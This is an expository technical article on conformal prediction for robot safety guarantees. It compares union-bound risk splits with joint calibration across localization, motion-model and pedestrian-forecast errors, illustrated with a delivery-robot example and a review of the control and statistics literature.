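# Union bounds and joint calibration for safety claims that combine several learned components

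## One safety claim that rests on several learned components

Most mobile robots contain parts that engineers train on data instead of deriving from physics. One network turns camera images into a position, another model predicts how the vehicle will respond to a command, and a third forecasts where nearby people will walk. Each part makes errors, and to prove that the robot will not hit anyone, engineers have to assume a limit on those errors. They usually assume a separate bound for each part, such as a maximum error in centimetres for the position and another for the forecast. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's past errors into a bound on its next one, can supply each bound, along with the probability that it fails. This works well for a single part, but the operator of a robot with several learned parts wants a single probability for the claim that the whole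 robot is safe.

Suppose a delivery robot must cross a pedestrian's path. It plans over H = 20 time steps and relies on K = 3 learned components, where a component is any learned part whose error the safety proof has to bound. Camera localization estimates where the robot is. A learned motion model predicts where a sequence of commands will take it. A pedestrian predictor forecasts the pedestrian's position at each of the 20 steps. An episode is one complete crossing, from the first image to the last step. The operator accepts at most a δ = 0.06 probability per episode that any of the three errors exceeds its bound at any step.

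### A deterministic half and a statistical half

Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the three bounds in metres, and assume the simplest geometry, in which the errors add up. If the plan puts the robot and pedestrian D metres apart at some step, their true distance is at least D minus the three errors, by the triangle inequality. Let c be the distance at which the two bodies touch. If no error exceeds its bound, a planner that keeps D above c + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ at every step cannot cause a collision. With bounds of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40 m and c = 0.50 m, the planned distance must stay above 1.15 m. The extra 0.65 m is the safety margin, the clearance needed to keep bounded errors from causing a violation.

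This argument is deterministic. If every error stays within its bound, the robot is safe. Let G be the event that all three errors stay within their bounds at all 20 steps. G implies safety by the geometric argument, and the statistical guarantee is P(G) ≥ 1 − δ, so P(safe) ≥ P(G) ≥ 1 − δ = 0.94. The true collision rate can be well below δ, because a miss, the event that an actual error exceeds its calibrated bound, need not end in a collision. For example, the pedestrian may have stepped away from the robot.

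A recent proof for perception error clearly separates the probabilistic and deterministic halves. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, treat a vehicle that gets only noisy position readings and has to estimate the rest of its state. They record the largest estimation error in each of 500 simulated runs, derive from these a radius that a new run exceeds with probability at most 5%, and in effect inflate every obstacle to allow for it. The deterministic half shows that the vehicle is certain to be safe if the error stays within this radius at all sampling times. An assumed limit on how fast errors can grow covers the gaps between samples, the inflated obstacle covers every true state compatible with the estimate, and a filter on the control commands keeps the estimate out of the inflated obstacle. The error stays within the radius with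 probability at least 95%, so the vehicle is safe with at least that probability. In their simulations it was safe more often than that, which they attribute to worst-case assumptions in the deterministic half. If the assumed growth limit is wrong, or the filter finds no admissible command, the proof no longer supports the safety claim, however much calibration data is collected.

Other groups make the same kind of claim with different methods. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) computes reachable sets, which are guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach while the perception error stays within its bound. If the bound holds along a whole run with probability 1 − α, the sets contain the whole run with at least that probability. The method was tested on a simulated car climbing a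 hill, and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extended it to a one-tenth-scale racing car that perceives its track by LiDAR. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) enlarges the boxes that an obstacle detector draws around furniture so that, with a chosen probability over new rooms, they enclose every real obstacle. Any planner that is safe given correct boxes is then safe with at least that probability.

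Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, compare the path that an approximate dynamics model predicts with the path the real system takes. They bound the largest gap over the run and shrink both the free space and the goal region by that amount, so an ordinary planner can treat the model as exact. On a simulated quadrotor with a neural-network model, every plan the planner returned at a prescribed level of 90% reached its goal without a collision, against about 55% for plans made on the unadjusted model. The planner found a plan less often as the prescribed level rose, because there was less free space. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, also put conformal intervals around a learned dynamics model, and then check whether any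 state inside them is unsafe. *CoCoNav* (2026) calibrates pedestrian forecasts for a robot moving through a crowd, but it adjusts its bounds as it goes and regulates the long-run frequency of misses rather than guaranteeing a probability for each episode.

Some of these groups take as given what others calibrate. Jahanshahi and Chen assume that the vehicle's dynamics are known, as do Waite and colleagues. Dixit and colleagues assume that the robot knows its own state and that the obstacles stand still. Natraj and colleagues start from a known position among known obstacles. The delivery robot can't rely on any of these assumptions. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), on control from camera images, is closer to the robot's situation. Its safety claim needs two separately calibrated quantities: a bound on the error of a learned dynamics model, and a region of states that resemble the data used to train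 that model.

### How split conformal prediction sets one bound

Split conformal prediction is the standard way to bound the miss rate of a single component, such as the pedestrian predictor, at a level α that the operator will accept. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

1. Train the predictor and freeze it. Then collect n further episodes that played no part in the training, recording where the pedestrian really went.
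2. Give each of these episodes a score, a number that is large when the prediction was bad (the literature's "nonconformity score"). Here the score is the largest distance, over the 20 steps, between the forecast and the true position.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Use the score in place m = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the bound, where the brackets mean rounding up.

Steps 2 to 4 are the calibration. With n = 99 and α = 0.06, m is 94, so the bound is the 94th smallest of the 99 scores, and five of the recorded episodes exceeded it. If m is larger than n, no such score exists and the bound is infinite, which happens at α = 0.06 whenever n is below 16.

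The scores come from held-out episodes because a model usually fits its training data better than new data, so scores from the training episodes would be too small. Otherwise, the recipe assumes very little about the predictor, which may be inaccurate and have errors that follow any distribution. A poor predictor gets a large bound, so the planner has to keep a large margin.

Suppose that the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Suppose also, for the moment, that no two of the 100 scores (the 99 old ones and the new one) are equal. Then the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It is among the 94 smallest exactly when at most 93 old scores lie below it, which is also exactly when it does not exceed the bound, the 94th smallest old score. The new episode therefore respects the bound with probability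 exactly 0.94.

For general n, the same reasoning gives a probability of m/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α because m came from rounding up. Ties can only raise the probability. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that without ties the probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so it exceeds the lower bound by no more than 1/(n+1).

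### Why the unit is a whole episode

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, so exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. It is still easy to violate. For example, the steps in 99 recorded crossings of 20 steps each are not 1,980 exchangeable data points. A forecast for step 20 is usually worse than one for step 1, so swapping the two changes the joint distribution. Errors within a crossing are also related. If the pedestrian turns round at step 8, the forecasts for the remaining steps all go wrong together, so two errors from one crossing are more alike than two from different crossings. Shuffling steps between crossings would destroy that pattern, whereas exchangeable data must have the same joint distribution in any order.

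A separate 94% bound for each step would not be enough either. As Ma and colleagues point out, prediction errors can be correlated across steps in any way, so guarantees for single steps do not combine into a guarantee for the whole trajectory. With 20 steps and a 6% miss rate at each, every episode could contain a miss.

Scoring whole episodes avoids both difficulties, provided that each episode starts with a fresh draw from the same distribution of crossings and the robot runs the same controller. Each episode gets a single score, so dependence between steps within an episode, however strong, does not make the scores of different episodes dependent. Jahanshahi and Chen state that their method does not require independence within a run.

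Calibration itself can violate the proviso about the controller. A larger bound makes the planner keep further from obstacles, so the robot sees the scene from other positions and its localization errors no longer come from the distribution that the engineers recorded. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore collect their runs with the safety filter already on and repeat the calibration until the radius stops changing. In their example, the repetition changes nothing because the control input cancels out of the error. Dixit and colleagues use a more robust method, scoring each room by the worst detection from any position in it (in practice, from a fixed sample of positions), so the score doesn't depend on the robot's route. In 100 simulated test rooms, this kept the rate of missed obstacles below every threshold they set. When they calibrated on an average over positions instead, the rate exceeded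 every threshold.

### What the 94% is an average over

The probability in the rank argument is over the random draw of both the n calibration episodes and the new episode. If many engineering teams each recorded their own 99 crossings, computed a bound and then watched one new crossing, the bound would hold for about 94% of the teams. Lindemann and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a simulated robot with noisy sensors and a target of 95%. Over 500 repetitions, the bound held in 96.3% of cases with a calibration set of 100, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000.

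A team has only one calibration set, and the probability that its bound holds in a new episode depends on which set it drew. If the scores have a continuous distribution, this probability follows a beta distribution across calibration sets. For n = 99 and α = 0.06 the parameters are 94 and 6, which gives a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of about 0.024, so a bound that fails in 8% of crossings would not be unusual. With 999 episodes the standard deviation falls to about 0.0075. A team can guard against an unlucky set by calibrating to a stricter level than it needs. Dixit and colleagues choose the level so that the miss rate stays below their target with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration set.

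The averaging over new episodes is harder to remove. Natraj and colleagues stress that their probability is guaranteed only for tasks drawn at random from the same distribution, not for each task. Suppose one crossing in ten is at dusk, and the pedestrian forecast exceeds its bound in 42% of those crossings and in 2% of the others. The average is 6%, and the guarantee holds, even though the rate is 42% for a pedestrian who always crosses at dusk.

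### Three bounds at once

Suppose the engineers calibrate all three components this way, each at 94%. Each bound alone then fails in at most 6% of episodes. How often does at least one of the three fail?

Even if all three calibrations are correct, they do not determine how often all three bounds hold at once. Suppose each component misses in exactly six of 100 crossings. The misses might all fall in the same six crossings, for instance because a low sun blinds the camera that both localizes the robot and tracks the pedestrian, on evenings when the ground is also slippery. All three bounds then hold in 94 crossings. If the misses fall in 18 different crossings, all three hold in 82. If the misses are statistically independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.94³, or about 83%.

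So the operator who asked for δ = 0.06 may have got 0.18. Collecting more scores for each component separately would not show which value is right, because separate lists do not record how the errors occur together. The engineers could set stricter miss rates α₁, α₂ and α₃ that sum to 6%, which is safe under any dependence between the errors (the union bound). They could also calibrate on one score that covers all three components in the same episodes, or on the combined clearance that the planner actually uses. Each of these options can bring the chance of any miss down to 6%. The engineers still have to decide which one does so with the smallest margin, needs only data they can realistically collect, and still holds after a change in the robot or its surroundings.

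## The case for separate bounds added by the union bound

Setting stricter separate miss rates changes engineers' existing work the least of the three options. One team tests camera localization in a hall where fixed cameras record the robot's true position. Another drives the robot around a test track to check its motion model, and a third compares pedestrian forecasts with recordings of people crossing streets. No team needs another team's data. The project leader gives each team a miss rate, and the team calibrates its own bound to that rate. The probability of any miss is then at most the sum of the rates.

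Separate bounds also make updates easier. If the pedestrian team replaces its predictor, it recalibrates one bound and the other two remain valid, as long as the new forecasts do not change how the robot drives and therefore the inputs to the other components. The bounds can also come from different methods. If a manufacturer sells a laser scanner with an error limit and a tested failure rate, the engineers can add that rate to the conformal ones. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026) mix methods like this to search for treatments that must not do noticeably worse than standard care. They cannot observe how a patient on the new treatment would have done under standard care, so they put a conformal bound on that outcome. They then count the bound's miss rate together with the violations that a separate online procedure allows.

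### A proof in two lines

For a new episode, let M_k be the event that component k misses, and let 1(M) equal 1 if M happens and 0 otherwise.

1. 1(M₁ or … or M_K) ≤ 1(M₁) + … + 1(M_K), because any miss makes at least one term on the right equal to 1.
2. Taking expectations on both sides gives P(any miss) ≤ P(M₁) + … + P(M_K) ≤ α₁ + … + α_K.

The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations even when the terms depend on each other, so the proof requires no assumption about dependence. The union bound is also called Boole's inequality. *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (Baheri and Amiri Shahbazi, 2025) gives the same argument for K conformal predictors whose miss rates add up to the target.

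For the delivery robot, an equal Bonferroni split (a division of δ among the components) gives each component α_k = 0.06/3 = 0.02. A team with 99 calibration episodes then uses its second-largest score (the 98th smallest) as the bound, instead of the 94th smallest. All three bounds hold together with probability at least 0.94, as the operator asked, whether or not the calibration sets overlap. Teams can also add up the risks of drawing an unlucky calibration set. If each team keeps its miss rate below 0.02 with 99% probability over its own set, all three do so with probability at least 97%.

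Each team's score is the largest error in a crossing, so a rate of 0.02 already covers all 20 steps. But a single bound for the whole crossing makes the planner allow for as much error in a forecast for the next step as in one for step 20. The engineers can avoid this by calibrating a separate bound for each component at each step. There are then 3 × 20 = 60 possible misses, and an equal split leaves a rate of 0.06/60 = 0.001 for each. At that rate, a finite bound needs at least 999 calibration episodes.

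How much larger the bounds become depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If the tail is exponential, so that P(error > b) = e^(−b/σ), where the scale σ is also the average error, the bound at miss rate α is σ ln(1/α). This is 2.8σ at a rate of 0.06, 3.9σ at 0.02 and 6.9σ at 0.001. Dividing the allowed miss rate by 60, from 0.06 to 0.001, therefore makes the bound about two and a half times as large. With heavier tails, the bound would grow faster.

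### Why the separate rates give nothing better

Could the engineers claim less than 6% from the same three rates? Only if they know something about how the misses fall together.

Suppose the components miss at rates of exactly α₁, …, α_K. The probability that at least one misses is no smaller than the largest α_k, because that component alone misses this often, and no larger than the sum of the rates, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. Every value in between is possible. Suppose a point is chosen uniformly at random on a circle of circumference 1, and component k misses when the point lands on its arc of length α_k. Each component then misses at its stated rate, and the probability of any miss is the total length of circle that the arcs cover. This is the largest α_k when the shorter arcs all lie within the longest, and sliding the arcs apart gradually until they lie end to end gives every value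 up to the upper bound. With three rates of 0.02, the probability can be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06.

Knowing the full distribution of each component's errors would not narrow this range. Whatever those distributions are, one can arrange each component's errors around the circle so that the largest fall on that component's arc. This leaves the distributions unchanged, and the misses still never coincide.

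In practice, two components can have misses that rarely coincide. Glare from a low sun needs a clear sky, and slippery ground usually needs rain. If glare causes most of the localization misses and rain causes most of the motion model's, the two will seldom happen in the same crossing, and the sum of their rates will be close to the actual rate of crossings with at least one miss.

Engineers sometimes assume independence to get a smaller total, but this gains very little at low miss rates. Three components that miss independently at a rate of 0.02 have a total miss rate of 1 − 0.98³ = 0.0588, compared with the union bound's 0.06. Keeping the total at 0.06 would therefore allow each component a rate of 0.0204 instead of 0.02. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (Muthali, Shen and colleagues, 2023) assumes independence for a car that predicts the motion of the N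 nearest road users. It sets each road user's miss rate to 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N) to keep the total at δ, and its proof assumes that the road users act independently given what has happened so far. Two drivers who brake for the same hazard, or for each other, can violate this assumption. The effect would be small, since three components with miss rates of 0.0204 have a total of at most 6.12%, even if their misses never coincide. But the union bound avoids the assumption and lowers each component's allowed miss rate by only 0.04 percentage points, so there is little reason to assume independence.

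A formula can also assume independence implicitly. When Avery and colleagues combine their conformal miss rate with the online violation rate, they subtract the product of the two to avoid counting joint failures twice. This is correct if the failures are independent, but it subtracts too much if they occur together less often than independence implies. In their example, four conformal bounds at 0.01 each are taken from a total allowance of 0.05. The plain union bound leaves 0.0100 and their formula leaves 0.0104, so the correction hardly matters here either. It matters more that the four bounds use up four fifths of the allowance, which Avery and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

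A joint bound can therefore be much tighter than the union bound only if the components' misses tend to coincide. Whether real components miss together often enough has to be measured.

### Giving the least accurate component the most misses

The proof does not require equal rates. For the planner, only the sum of the three bounds matters, so the engineers should choose the α_k that add up to δ and make this sum smallest.

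Suppose the scores have exponential tails, with a scale of σ = 0.1 m for localization, 0.1 m for the motion model and 0.4 m for the pedestrian forecast. (These are larger errors than in the earlier illustration, where 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40 m were the bounds themselves.) The total margin is

B = σ₁ ln(1/α₁) + σ₂ ln(1/α₂) + σ₃ ln(1/α₃).

Raising α_k by a tiny amount ε shortens the margin by εσ_k/α_k. If this saving were larger for one component than for another, the engineers could move some of the allowance across and shorten the total. At the minimum, σ_k/α_k is therefore the same for every component, which gives

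α_k = δσ_k / (σ₁ + … + σ_K).

The best miss rate is proportional to the component's error scale. Here the pedestrian predictor gets two thirds of the allowance.

| Component | Scale σ | Equal split: α | Bound | Best split: α | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 0.1 m | 0.02 | 0.39 m | 0.01 | 0.46 m |
| Motion model | 0.1 m | 0.02 | 0.39 m | 0.01 | 0.46 m |
| Pedestrian forecast | 0.4 m | 0.02 | 1.56 m | 0.04 | 1.29 m |
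| Total (from unrounded bounds) | | 0.06 | 2.35 m | 0.06 | 2.21 m |

The two accurate components can take stricter rates, because halving the miss rate of either one widens its bound by only 7 cm. This lets the pedestrian bound shrink by 28 cm, for a net saving of 14 cm, or about 6%. The 14 cm would be the same for any δ, because changing δ multiplies all the rates in both splits by the same factor. The saving grows when the components are more unequal. If one component caused almost all of the error and the scales still summed to 0.6 m, the best split would need about 1.69 m instead of 2.35 m.

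The engineers do not need to know the scales precisely. Suppose they believe the pedestrian scale is 0.2 m when it is really 0.4 m. They would choose rates of 0.015, 0.015 and 0.03, and the total margin would be 2.24 m, only 3 cm above the minimum. The guarantee would still hold, since it depends only on the sum of the rates.

The same reasoning extends to other error distributions, as long as their densities keep falling further out. Widening a bound slightly removes misses in proportion to the error density at that bound, so the best split gives all the components the same error density at their bounds.

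Statisticians have studied a related problem in which several scores describe the same unknown quantity. In *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) intersect the scores' prediction sets and divide the allowance to make the intersection as small as possible. They find that a more informative score should get a larger share and that a redundant one may get none. The robot's engineers must give every component some share, because a component allowed no misses would have an infinite bound.

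Baheri and Amiri Shahbazi treat nearly the same problem and reach the opposite conclusion, that the scores whose sets shrink fastest should get the smallest miss rates. Their derivation does not support this. At their optimum, the same small increase in any score's miss rate must shrink its set by the same proportion. In the usual case, where each further increase shrinks a set by a smaller proportion than the one before, a score whose set shrinks faster needs a larger miss rate to reach that common proportion.

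### Risk allocation in control

Control engineers worked out unequal splits before anyone applied them to learned components. They used them for chance constraints, which require a vehicle to avoid failure with at least a stated probability. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, introduced the idea with a racing car that may hit a wall with probability at most 0.1% over the whole race. A driver who keeps the same distance from the wall everywhere wastes time. It is better to drive close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the path a lot, and stay well clear on the straight, where a narrow margin gains almost nothing. Ono and Williams called the division of the permitted risk among time steps a risk allocation.

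Their algorithm starts from an equal split of δ over the T time steps and then improves it.

1. Plan the best path given the current margins.
2. Find the steps at which the path does not touch its margin. The true risk there is below the allotted risk, so reduce the allotment part of the way towards the true value.
3. Share out the freed risk equally among the steps at which the path does touch its margin, which narrows those margins.
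4. Plan again, and stop when the path no longer improves noticeably.

No round can make the plan worse, because step 2 still allows the current path and step 3 only loosens constraints. In one test, an underwater vehicle had to stay as close as possible to the floor of Monterey Bay over 20 time steps, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. An equal split allows a 0.25% chance per time step. The algorithm assigns less risk than this wherever the seabed falls away faster than the vehicle can follow.

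Later that year, Ono and Williams proved in *Iterative Risk Allocation* that for linear systems with Gaussian noise and a convex cost, finding the best allocation is a convex problem whenever the total permitted risk is at most 50%, so any local optimum is the best overall. They also criticized an earlier method for fixing every share at the same value, which made its plans needlessly cautious. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) traces replacing one joint constraint with several separate ones to Prékopa in 1999, and credits Ono and Williams with the idea of allocating the risk.

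How the permitted risk is allocated can make a large difference. In an example from *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), a vehicle steered with equal shares had a true risk far below the permitted risk. With optimized shares, the true risk was only slightly below the permitted risk over the whole horizon. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still uses the technique, starting from the same inequality to split a joint constraint into separate ones whose risks sum to the permitted total.

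### Why the split has to come before the calibration

These controllers can adjust their risk allocation for every new plan because they assume a known noise distribution, which lets them calculate the exact margin for any share of the risk. A team that calibrates on recorded errors can only estimate each margin, and this limits when it may choose how to split the risk.

With 99 calibration episodes per component, the available miss rates are whole hundredths, and there are ten ways to divide six hundredths among three components so that each gets at least one. Suppose the engineers compute the total margin for all ten splits and pick the split with the smallest total. Each total contains some sampling error, and the smallest is more likely than the others to be too small by chance. The guarantee for a single split chosen without looking at the scores therefore does not carry over to a split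 chosen this way.

Xu and colleagues analyse how the choice of split affects coverage. Any fixed split keeps the promised coverage for any number of calibration points. Choosing the split on the calibration data breaks exchangeability, because the new data point no longer plays the same role as the old ones, so the miss rate can exceed the target. They prove that the excess is at most of the order of √(log(Kn)/n). This bound shrinks towards zero as the calibration set grows, but it gives little assurance when the set is small.

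Their simplest remedy is to divide the held-out data in two, using one part to choose how to split the total error rate and the other to calibrate. This restores the exact guarantee but leaves fewer episodes for calibration. They also offer a version that uses all the data for both purposes, but it must repeat the optimization for every possible value of the unknown quantity, which takes a lot of computation for continuous quantities such as positions. The robot's engineers have an easier option because the formula needs only rough error scales. They can take these from old test drives or a pilot run, then write down the three rates before they open the calibration data.

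They also have to keep the split the same from one crossing to the next. The miss rate is an average over crossings, and localization may be at its worst in narrow passages, which is where a planner might want to allow it a higher miss rate to shrink its margin. With bounds calibrated this way, the planner therefore can't take more risk where it helps most, as the racing driver does, unless the calibration accounts for how the planner chooses.

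### In safety filters and obstacle avoidance

Most robotics papers that add up conformal miss rates do so over time steps. In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) start with a controller that learned by trial and error to steer among moving agents but sometimes hits them. They add a safety filter, a second network that follows the controller's intended path as closely as it can while avoiding the areas where the agents may be. A trajectory predictor estimates the agents' future positions, and conformal prediction puts a circle around each estimate. To cover all T steps of a mission with probability 1 − δ, they calibrate each step to a miss rate of δ/T.

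In simulation, the filter reduced the collisions of one learned controller by 80%. The design suits separate teams because the filter works with any predictor and with a controller that another team has already trained. However, the 1 − δ guarantee covers the circles and doesn't ensure that the robot stays out of them. The filter network learns to respect the required distances only approximately, so the robot may enter a circle even when the circle is correct. The proof also assumes that the agents do not react to the robot.

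Vu and Nguyen (2026), in *Safe-Ballbot*, use conformal bounds for a robot that balances on a single ball and has to lean to accelerate. Its planner looks 25 steps ahead and, at each step, enlarges every obstacle by a radius calibrated for that step. Vu and Nguyen note that calibrating every step at α/N, where N is the number of steps, would cover the whole horizon "at the price of larger radii". With a 90% target, the miss rate allowed at each step would be 0.004.

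In their experiments, they calibrate each of the 25 steps at 0.1 instead of the smaller rates that a useful union bound would need. In tests, the bounds held at each step in 89% to 91% of cases, as intended. But the 25 rates add up to 2.5, which is more than 1, so the union bound gives no guarantee for the whole horizon. The robot still avoided every collision in 30 random crossing scenarios, while a planner without the enlarged obstacles had some. This is encouraging evidence about the controller, but it is not the proof that the delivery robot's operator wants.

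Even at 0.004 per step, the guarantee would cover only one plan. The ballbot makes a new plan every tenth of a second, so a claim about a complete run would also have to cover misses in later plans. Vu and Nguyen add a fixed 10 cm for the gap between the planned path and the path the robot follows. The largest gap in four simulated scenarios with known obstacle motion was 4.5 cm, so the allowance looks generous, but it has no stated miss rate. To get a single probability for the whole system, one would have to calibrate this allowance too and add its miss rate to the sum.

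The same radii show why separate bounds for each step are attractive despite the stricter rates. They grow from 1.7 cm at the start of the horizon to 18 cm after one second and 61 cm after two and a half. A single radius for all the steps would have to be at least 61 cm, and the planner would have to keep that far away from obstacles even at the start of the horizon, when their predicted positions are almost exact.

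Ma and colleagues describe the union bound as the simple way to get from single steps to a whole trajectory, but they calibrate a tighter bound for the trajectory directly. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses the union bound. The method estimates, for each true state of the world, how often the robot's perception will report each possible observation, and puts a confidence interval around each probability. The union bound then limits the chance that any interval is wrong. The errors are certain to be related, because the probabilities for one state must sum to 1, and the paper justifies the union bound on the grounds that it holds under arbitrary dependence. It adds that a joint confidence region could replace the union bound if it used this kind of structure.

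## The case for one joint score over all components and time steps

The union bound treats the delivery robot's 60 errors (three components at each of 20 steps) as 60 separate chances of a miss, but the operator only wants to know how often a crossing contains any miss. Several research groups therefore score each crossing by the largest of its errors, each measured relative to its expected size, and calibrate that score once at the full miss rate of δ = 0.06. They do not need the union bound because they do not divide δ among the errors.

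Let e_kt be the error of component k at step t, and let σ_kt be a positive scale, roughly the size of error that the engineers expect from this component at this step. The score of a crossing is the normalized maximum

R = max e_kt/σ_kt, over all components k and steps t.

In a crossing with R = 2.5, the largest error relative to its scale was 2.5 times that scale. The engineers compute R for each of n = 99 recorded crossings and take the 94th smallest value as the threshold q. The bound for component k at step t is then qσ_kt, so one threshold yields all 60 bounds. Each recording has to contain the true values for all three components, and teams that test their components separately do not normally collect such recordings.

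### Why all 60 bounds hold together

1. The largest of the 60 ratios is at most q exactly when every ratio is at most q. Since the scales are positive, e_kt/σ_kt ≤ q means the same as e_kt ≤ qσ_kt. So R ≤ q exactly when all 60 bounds hold.
2. The engineers compute R by the same fixed formula in every crossing. If the 99 recorded crossings and the new one are exchangeable, so are their 100 scores.
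3. By the rank argument for a single component, the new score is at most q with probability at least 1 − δ. By step 1, all 60 bounds hold together with at least that probability.

*Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives essentially this proof for a robot moving among several people or vehicles. Like the union bound, the proof holds however the errors within a crossing depend on one another.

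The two methods differ in how far the true miss rate can fall below δ. With a joint score, the limits are the same as for a single component. If no two scores are equal, all 60 bounds hold together with probability between 1 − δ and 1 − δ + 1/(n+1). The exact miss rate is then ⌊(n+1)δ⌋/(n+1), which is 0.06 here (the brackets mean rounding down). *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* (Fan and Sesia, 2025) states both limits for any fixed rule that turns a list of errors into one score. *COINS* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same exact miss rate for a method that keeps separate thresholds.

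Separate bounds have no such upper limit. With 60 miss rates of 0.001, the share of crossings with a miss can be anywhere from 0.1% to 6%. If it is 1%, the planner keeps a larger margin than the operator asked for.

Joint calibration tightens the bounds most when the errors rise and fall together. If every error has an exponential tail and mean σ_kt, the union bound requires each of the 60 bounds to be 6.91 times its scale, as in the previous section. With a large calibration set, the joint threshold is about 2.8 if all 60 errors rise and fall together, the same as for a single error, but 6.88 if they are independent. The engineers don't have to know how the errors depend on each other, because the recorded scores already reflect it. Forecast errors at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so much of the gain probably comes from combining time steps rather than components.

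Yu and colleagues also point out that a joint score needs less data. A finite joint threshold requires no more crossings than a single bound, however many errors enter the maximum. Here that means 16 crossings, compared with 999 for 60 separate bounds.

If many crossings can share the same score, for example because the engineers round errors to whole centimetres, the upper limit fails but the lower limit still holds. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), a paper on answering questions with several tiers of language models, attributes some of its below-target measured miss rates to such ties. Fan and Sesia suggest breaking ties by adding a little random noise to the errors.

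### Why the errors need scales

Fan and Sesia point out that a score can have exactly the right miss rate and still give some bounds that are far too wide. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using conformal prediction. For a normalized maximum, this means choosing the scales.

One reason for scales is that errors come in different units. Fan and Sesia give the example of a bank that forecasts a customer's monthly spending, use of credit and credit score. Taking the maximum of an error in money and an error in points makes no sense until each is divided by a scale in the same unit. A robot has the same problem if it estimates its position in metres and its heading in radians.

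Scales are also needed when all the errors are in metres, because some are much larger than others. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* that forecast errors usually grow over time, so without scales the last step would normally set the bound for every step.

Suppose the typical localization error is 5 cm at every step, while the typical motion-model error grows by 0.5 cm per step and the typical pedestrian-forecast error grows by 2 cm per step. If the engineers use these typical errors as scales and the threshold comes out at q = 3, they get the following bounds.

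| Component | Scale at step 1 | Scale at step 20 | Bound at step 1 | Bound at step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 5 cm | 5 cm | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| Motion model | 0.5 cm | 10 cm | 1.5 cm | 30 cm |
| Pedestrian forecast | 2 cm | 40 cm | 6 cm | 120 cm |
| Total margin | | | 22.5 cm | 165 cm |

Without scales, the same recordings would give one threshold for all 60 errors. It could not exceed 120 cm, because no error was larger than that in the 94 crossings with R ≤ 3. If it were 110 cm, the pedestrian bounds for the last two steps would shrink slightly and all the other bounds would grow. The planner would have to allow 330 cm at every step, including the first, where the three errors typically add up to less than 8 cm.

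Only the ratios between the scales affect the bounds. If the engineers double every scale, every score halves, so q halves and the bounds stay the same. Badly chosen ratios make some bounds wider than necessary, but the 94% guarantee holds for any positive scales chosen in advance.

### Choosing the scales before the calibration

"In advance" means before the engineers use the final calibration data. Suppose they compute the localization scale from the 99 calibration crossings themselves, and one of these contains a freak error of 2 m. That error raises the localization scale, which lowers that crossing's own score. A freak error in the new crossing would not lower its score in this way, because the new crossing was not used to compute the scales. The calibration scores are therefore slightly too small compared with the new one, and misses can occur in more than 6% of crossings. Fan and Sesia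 find that this shortcut tends to work well with large samples, but it has no guarantee for any particular n.

The same rule applies to every other setting that affects the score. In *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories*, Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia (2024) start from a forecast band that widens after each wrong prediction and narrows after each correct one. They score a trajectory by the furthest it strays outside its band at any step, then widen the whole band by the conformal threshold of this score. They warn that trying several values for how quickly the band adapts, and keeping the one with the most appealing bands, would invalidate the guarantee.

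A fixed rule for the scales can give different scales in different crossings. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a score that divides each error by a second model's estimate of the error's likely size, given the input. The delivery robot could, for example, use larger scales at dusk, when the pedestrian forecast is poor, and smaller ones in daylight. The bounds would then be wider at dusk and narrower in daylight, and the misses might be less concentrated at dusk. The engineers only have to choose and freeze the second model before calibration.

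As with the Bonferroni split, the engineers can set aside some of the recordings for choosing the scales, but they have only 99 crossings. If they use 49 for the scales, only 50 remain for the threshold, and the standard deviation of the coverage between calibration sets rises from about 0.024 to 0.033.

Fan and Sesia avoid the split by using all the calibration data for both the scales and the threshold. They subtract the average error from each error and divide by the standard deviation, so each bound has the form mean + q × standard deviation. If they could compute the mean and standard deviation from all 100 crossings, including the new one, the scores would stay exchangeable because every crossing would contribute in the same way. The errors in the new crossing are unknown, so they consider every value these could take and find a bound that is large enough in the worst case. The first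 version is very cautious. A second version gives tighter bounds by dividing the possible values into regions and working out a worst case for each. Fan and Sesia derive formulas that keep the computation manageable for both versions.

### Typical errors on training data

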